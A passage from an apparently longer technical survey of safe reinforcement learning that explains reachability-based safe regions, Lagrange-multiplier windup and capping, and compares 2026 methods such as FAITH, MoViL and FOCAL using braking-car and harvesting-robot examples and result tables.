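Zhao's evaluator learned which states an agent can reach, while a much larger body of research has agents learn from which states they can still stay safe. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, under a limit. The cost might be the number of collisions, or how far a robot's arm enters the space around a person. Although such an agent is a maximizer, it depends on the same kind of estimate as an aspiration-based agent, and researchers have measured what happens when that estimate is too broad or too narrow.

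### The states from which an agent can stay safe

A state can look harmless when it is already too late to avoid harm. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second, it needs 40 meters to stop. Like Lee's cart near the wall, it can no longer stop in time if an obstacle is 30 meters away. The safe region consists of the states from which some policy avoids harm at every later step.

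Let h(s) measure the harm in state s, with positive values for a violation. If actions have certain outcomes, the lowest peak harm the agent can still achieve after action a is

Q(s, a) = the larger of h(s) and the smallest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

An action is safe if this value is at most 0, and a state belongs to the safe region if it has at least one safe action. Engineers call this method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It resembles the recursion for the lowest feasible return, except that it keeps the worst value along the way instead of the sum. Outside safety, *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to block actions that would undo a robot's progress, such as dropping an item it has just picked up.

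Many systems give the agent one rule inside the region and another outside it. In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent inside the region maximizes its reward without ever causing a violation, and an agent outside it ignores the reward and minimizes the peak harm. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) separates reward from recovery in the same way.

### Braking too late and giving up too early

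Suppose the car estimates that it can brake at 8 meters per second squared. By that estimate it can stop within 25 meters, so it keeps its speed until the obstacle is that close. It then brakes as hard as it can but still hits the obstacle at 12 meters per second. Like the harvester that deferred its work, the car discovers its true limit too late. It had to start braking at least 40 meters away, when its estimate still indicated that it could wait.

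Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this error with an agent that moves along a line by controlling its acceleration. The agent must stay within 1 unit of the center, but its reward is highest 2 units away. One safety filter used a simplified model that ignored the limit on acceleration. With the filter on a loose setting, the agent left the permitted zone in every episode, including those that began in the safe region. With a strict setting, it stayed safe 99.95 percent of the time, but its return was −241, compared with −219 for the best safe controller.

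A car can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate its brakes. If it calculates that it can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it predicts that it needs 100 meters to stop. When an obstacle appears 60 meters ahead, it treats a collision as unavoidable, brakes fully and stops with 20 meters to spare. This false alarm loses only a little time, but one would be more harmful if minimizing harm required something drastic. When someone pushes FAITH's humanoid robot hard towards a protected area, the robot gives up its balance and falls the other way. If a robot wrongly predicted that it couldn't recover from a light push, it would throw itself to the ground unnecessarily.

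An agent that explores under a pessimistic estimate of what is safe may not get started. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes an agent that collects data only where it can already guarantee safety. If its initial estimate of the safe region is empty, it stops in the first round because it has nowhere to gather the data that would correct the estimate.

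### When a cost limit becomes the objective

Many methods never compute the region. They add the cost to the objective with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier (it has nothing to do with the relative position λ of earlier sections). For a cost limit d, the agent maximizes

reward − λ · (cost − d)

and the designer's algorithm updates the weight after each round of training:

λ ← the larger of 0 and λ + η · (cost − d)

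where η is the step size. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* derives this update from the gradient of the objective, which equals the violation. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the weight likewise rises until the agent meets the limit.

Consider a harvesting robot that breaks some branches as it works. It can choose between four paces.

| Pace | Harvest (kg) | Broken branches |
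|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 9 |
| Moderate | 30 | 5 |
| Slow | 15 | 3 |
| Crawling | 1 | 2.9 |

With a limit of 4 branches and a step size of 1, the weight climbs from 0 to 8 in four rounds and then alternates between 7 and 8. The robot alternates between moderate and slow, so it breaks 4 branches per round on average, as intended.

Now suppose the owner believes that careful picking breaks only one branch and sets the limit at 2. No pace can meet it.

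| Round | λ | Pace | Broken branches | Excess | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | Moderate | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | Slow | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | Slow | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 134 | 141 | Crawling | 2.9 | 0.9 | 141.9 |

The weight keeps rising because every round violates the limit. For 130 rounds the robot picks slowly, which seems a sensible compromise. In round 134 it starts crawling, and gives up 14 kilograms of fruit to save a tenth of a branch. The owner asked for a large harvest with limited damage, but the robot now only minimizes damage.

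Ma and colleagues prove that the weight goes to infinity wherever no policy can meet the limit. They use this result by having their agent learn a separate weight for each state. A weight of zero means the state is comfortably safe, a finite positive weight means it lies on the boundary, and a weight above some threshold marks it as infeasible. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since no weight is infinite after finite training.

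A runaway weight also makes the agent slow to recover. Suppose the owner prunes the trees after 100 rounds, so that the robot breaks two fewer branches at every pace and the limit of 2 becomes attainable. The weight has reached 108 and falls by only 1 per round, so the robot keeps picking slowly for another 101 rounds before it tries the moderate pace again. Control engineers call this effect windup, and it also occurs in motors at their limit.

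### Capping the weight

The obvious remedy is to cap the weight at some value L. With L = 20, the robot under the impossible limit picks slowly forever and never crawls. After the pruning, it needs 13 rounds to readjust instead of 101. The cap also means that the robot will never sacrifice more than 20 kilograms of fruit to save one branch.

A cap that is too low lets the agent exceed a limit it could have met. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the excess. They assume that some policy meets the limit with room σ to spare, and write Δ for the most that any policy could gain over it in the objective. Once the agent and the weight have settled, the cost exceeds the limit by at most the larger of

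Δ/L − σ  and  ( √(σ² + 4Δ/β) − σ ) / 2

or not at all if both are negative or zero. The first expression comes from the cap. An agent at the cap prefers its own policy to the safe one, so its additional cost, multiplied by L, can't be worth more than Δ. The second comes from the way Yu and colleagues smooth the weight, where a larger β means a stronger reaction.

For the robot with a limit of 4, slow picking leaves σ = 1, and fast picking earns Δ = 25 more. A cap of 20 then allows an excess of at most 0.25 branches, and a cap of 25 or more allows none. The smoothing term is less helpful. At β = 0.1, the paper's default, it allows an excess of 15 branches, which is more than the robot could break. At β = 100 it allows only 0.2, but the paper's guarantee on the reward weakens in proportion to β. Yu and colleagues prove the bound for small problems that use tables instead of neural networks,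 so the only evidence for their larger experiments is the results themselves.

The bound does not apply when the limit is unattainable, because then no policy's cost is below the limit. But the argument about the cap still works if we compare the agent with the lowest-cost policy. At the cap, the agent's cost is at most Δ/L above the lowest possible, where Δ is now measured from that policy. For the robot, the lowest possible cost is 2.9. A cap of 20 guarantees a cost of at most 4.85, and the robot actually breaks 3.

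A cap also hides the signal that Ma and colleagues rely on. With L = 5, the robot settles on the moderate pace and the weight is 5 whether the limit is 4 or 2, so the owner can't tell from the weight which limit is impossible.

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents an algorithm that detects infeasible constraints separately from the policy it produces. When no policy can satisfy the constraints, one sequence in the algorithm diverges, and the rate of divergence gives a boundary that proves the problem is infeasible. The policy still converges, coming as close to satisfying the constraints as it can, which is similar to moving an infeasible aspiration to the nearest feasible value.

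Yu and colleagues designed their method mainly to keep the weight from switching abruptly. For a fixed policy, the exact solution sets the weight to zero when the average cost is below the limit and to its cap when the average cost is above it. Their weight changes gradually instead, and it can start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which the agent sees only images, only their method stayed within the cost limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, 7 percent of training updates were above the limit with their method, compared with 39 percent with the standard multiplier, and the final reward was almost the same.

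### How the 2026 systems learn the boundary

Learned boundaries tend to be too generous unless someone corrects them. The agent looks for the action with the lowest estimated harm, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Untried actions make this worse because their estimates are little more than guesses.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) developed FOCAL, which learns only from recorded data. It looks for the least harmful recorded action, using the higher of two learned estimates of each action's harm. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also restricts the search to recorded actions, using data from extreme driving.

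Taking the higher of two estimates only partly corrects the error. With ten equally harmful actions and independent errors of standard deviation σ, it reduces the average error from 1.54σ to about 0.7σ, which still makes the region too large. In this example, using four estimates removes the average error, and using more makes the agent pessimistic. The right number of estimates depends on how many actions there are and how independent the errors are, so a designer can't assume that an ensemble is cautious just because it takes the worst case.

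FOCAL has another safeguard in its scale of harm, which gives a safe state −1 and a violation 25. Like most such systems, it discounts the future by a factor γ per step, because the learning might not converge otherwise. An unavoidable violation k steps ahead then has the value

26 · γᵏ − 1

which drops below zero if the violation is far enough away. With γ = 0.99, the agent would consider a certain accident safe if it were more than 324 steps off. If a violation counted as 1 instead of 25, this would already happen after 69 steps. The large number has a price when outcomes are random, because an action that leads to an immediate violation 4 percent of the time then counts as unsafe.

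*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, which avoids the discount. MoViL starts with all states that are harmless now, an outer approximation of the states from which the agent can stay safe. In each round, it removes the states from which too few recorded actions lead to a state still in the set. After k rounds, the set should contain the states from which the agent can stay safe for k steps.

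If MoViL wrongly keeps a state, it can remove it in a later round, but a wrongly removed state never comes back, and other states that depended on it may be removed too. In a corridor where every state leads only to the next, one false removal near the end would eventually eliminate the whole corridor. MoViL therefore keeps any state from which a recorded episode stayed safe for long enough.

Wang and Zhang compared the learned region with a numerical reference for a car that must steer around an obstacle. FISOR is an earlier system that learns discounted values from records, and FVI is a method that is given the car's dynamics.

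| Method | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

FISOR made no dangerous mistakes in this test, but it rejected about one safe state in 18. MoViL's errors are more balanced, but a designer who cares only about safety might reasonably prefer FISOR's.

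FAITH learns by trial and error in simulation. One network estimates the peak harm that follows each action, and a backup policy looks for the least harmful action. A filter then makes the smallest change to the task policy's proposed action that keeps the estimated harm plus a margin at or below zero. If no action passes, the filter moves towards the least harmful one. A penalty weight λ controls this choice. The chosen action's estimated harm exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by λ, much like the excess under a capped multiplier.

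FAITH's estimate is reliable only where it has data, so Zhang and colleagues let the backup policy control the agent in some training episodes. Without these episodes, the safety rate on the line fell from 100 to 84 percent on average and varied widely between training runs. With the penalty weight at a quarter of its normal maximum, almost no episode on the line was safe.

Yang and colleagues guard most strictly against wrongly judging an action safe. Their agent keeps a set of possible next states for every action and takes an action only if every state in its set is safe. Each visit narrows the sets, so the region the agent considers safe grows. In their experiments, the agent never violated a constraint.

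*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the opposite danger. It trains a classifier to recognize which versions of a task have a safe solution and gives conditions under which the classifier won't reject a version that has one.

### What pessimism costs in reward

The humanoid experiment shows the downside of caution most clearly. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated robot with 29 joints walk near protected areas for 4,096 episodes. ROCBF is a filter based on a simplified model of the robot, and a lower setting makes it more cautious.

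| Filter | Safe episodes | Return | Share of unfiltered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 100% |
| ROCBF, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 86% |
| ROCBF, moderate setting (1) | 99.71% | 2,362 | 97% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 97% |

FAITH was as safe as the most cautious filter, but it lost 3 percent of the return while the filter lost 14 percent. So most of the filter's loss was avoidable and came from a poor estimate of what the robot could do.

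When the robot also received a push at the start, safety came with a larger loss of return. FAITH kept 85.5 percent of episodes safe, compared with 84.5 percent for the most cautious ROCBF filter, but its return was 31 percent lower because it gave up its balance more readily. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real robot, but without safety statistics. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee.

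Across tasks with recorded data, Wang and Zhang report the following averages. A cost of 1 is the permitted limit.

| Method | Reward, 8 robot tasks | Cost | Reward, 9 driving tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

CPQ penalizes unsafe and unfamiliar actions. In the driving tasks it stayed within the cost limit by achieving almost nothing, and in the robot tasks the same caution didn't keep it safe. MoViL met the limit in all 17 tasks but used only 3 to 4 percent of it. In one driving task, a rival method used 79 percent of the limit and earned a reward of 0.97, compared with MoViL's 0.79.

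FOCAL also met the limit in all 26 of its tasks, as did FISOR. FOCAL's average reward was well above FISOR's in two of the three groups of tasks and about the same in the driving group, where its cost was almost three times FISOR's. Keswani and colleagues used a stricter cost limit for the robot and driving tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with MoViL's.

More pessimism doesn't always bring more safety. MoViL keeps a state only if a minimum share of the recorded actions there seems safe. In a task with a flying drone, raising this minimum from 0.5 to 20 percent reduced both cost and reward. At 30 percent, the reward fell further but the cost rose. Wang and Zhang don't explain why, but MoViL's fallback may be the reason. When MoViL rejects an action, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost instead. In another of their experiments, an agent that always did this had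 a higher cost and a much lower reward than the full system. A boundary that is too strict may therefore make MoViL replace good actions with less safe ones.

Pessimism can also fail suddenly. Yang and colleagues' agent needs an upper bound on how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and action. They tried several bounds in a task where the correct value is 1.73.

| Assumed bound | Share of the true safe region found |
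|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10 percent did no harm, but one of 16 percent made the agent stop almost where it started. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high bound and lowering it until the agent finds a useful region, but never below the true value. This is hard to follow because the designer usually doesn't know the true value.

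A calibrated margin is more promising than a worst-case guess. Wang and Zhang's theory shows how large the margin should be if actions have deterministic outcomes. For example, if MoViL's estimated shares are off by at most 3 percentage points, and in some part of the safe region at least 20 percent of the recorded actions keep the agent there, then any threshold above 3 and up to 17 percent excludes every unsafe state and retains that part. If the errors could reach 10 points in either direction, no threshold could guarantee both results.

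Such a calculation requires measuring the error. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) starts from a learned boundary, selects states, runs the policy from them and checks whether the prediction was right. This works well in a simulator, where a wrong prediction harms no one.

### Which way an aspiration should lean

A designer who is unsure about a safety limit at least knows which error to avoid. A harvesting robot that may break 4 branches and breaks 3 has kept within the limit, though it has lost some fruit, whereas an agent with an aspiration of 4 misses it by as much with a return of 3 as with a return of 5. MoViL's unused allowance is a success for a safety system, but an agent that delivered 4 percent of its aspiration would be useless.

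The difference also affects how a cautious designer corrects the estimates. A safety system needs only the lowest harm it can achieve, so the designer can correct that one number upwards, while an aspiration needs a range, which the designer has to shrink from both ends using reference policies or a margin.

An aspiration also lacks a natural fallback. Outside the safe region, minimizing harm is at least the right direction, even if the robot that crawled to save a tenth of a branch took it too far. Dumas's agents fall back on maximizing, which can cause the damage that the aspiration was meant to prevent.

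Sometimes a designer knows that overshooting is worse than falling short, for instance if heavy picking damages the trees. The designer should then lower the target and leave the agent's yield estimate alone. Safety engineers' practice would suggest making the agent overestimate its yields so that it picks too little, but this backfires under the subtraction rule, as it did for the ten-day harvester.
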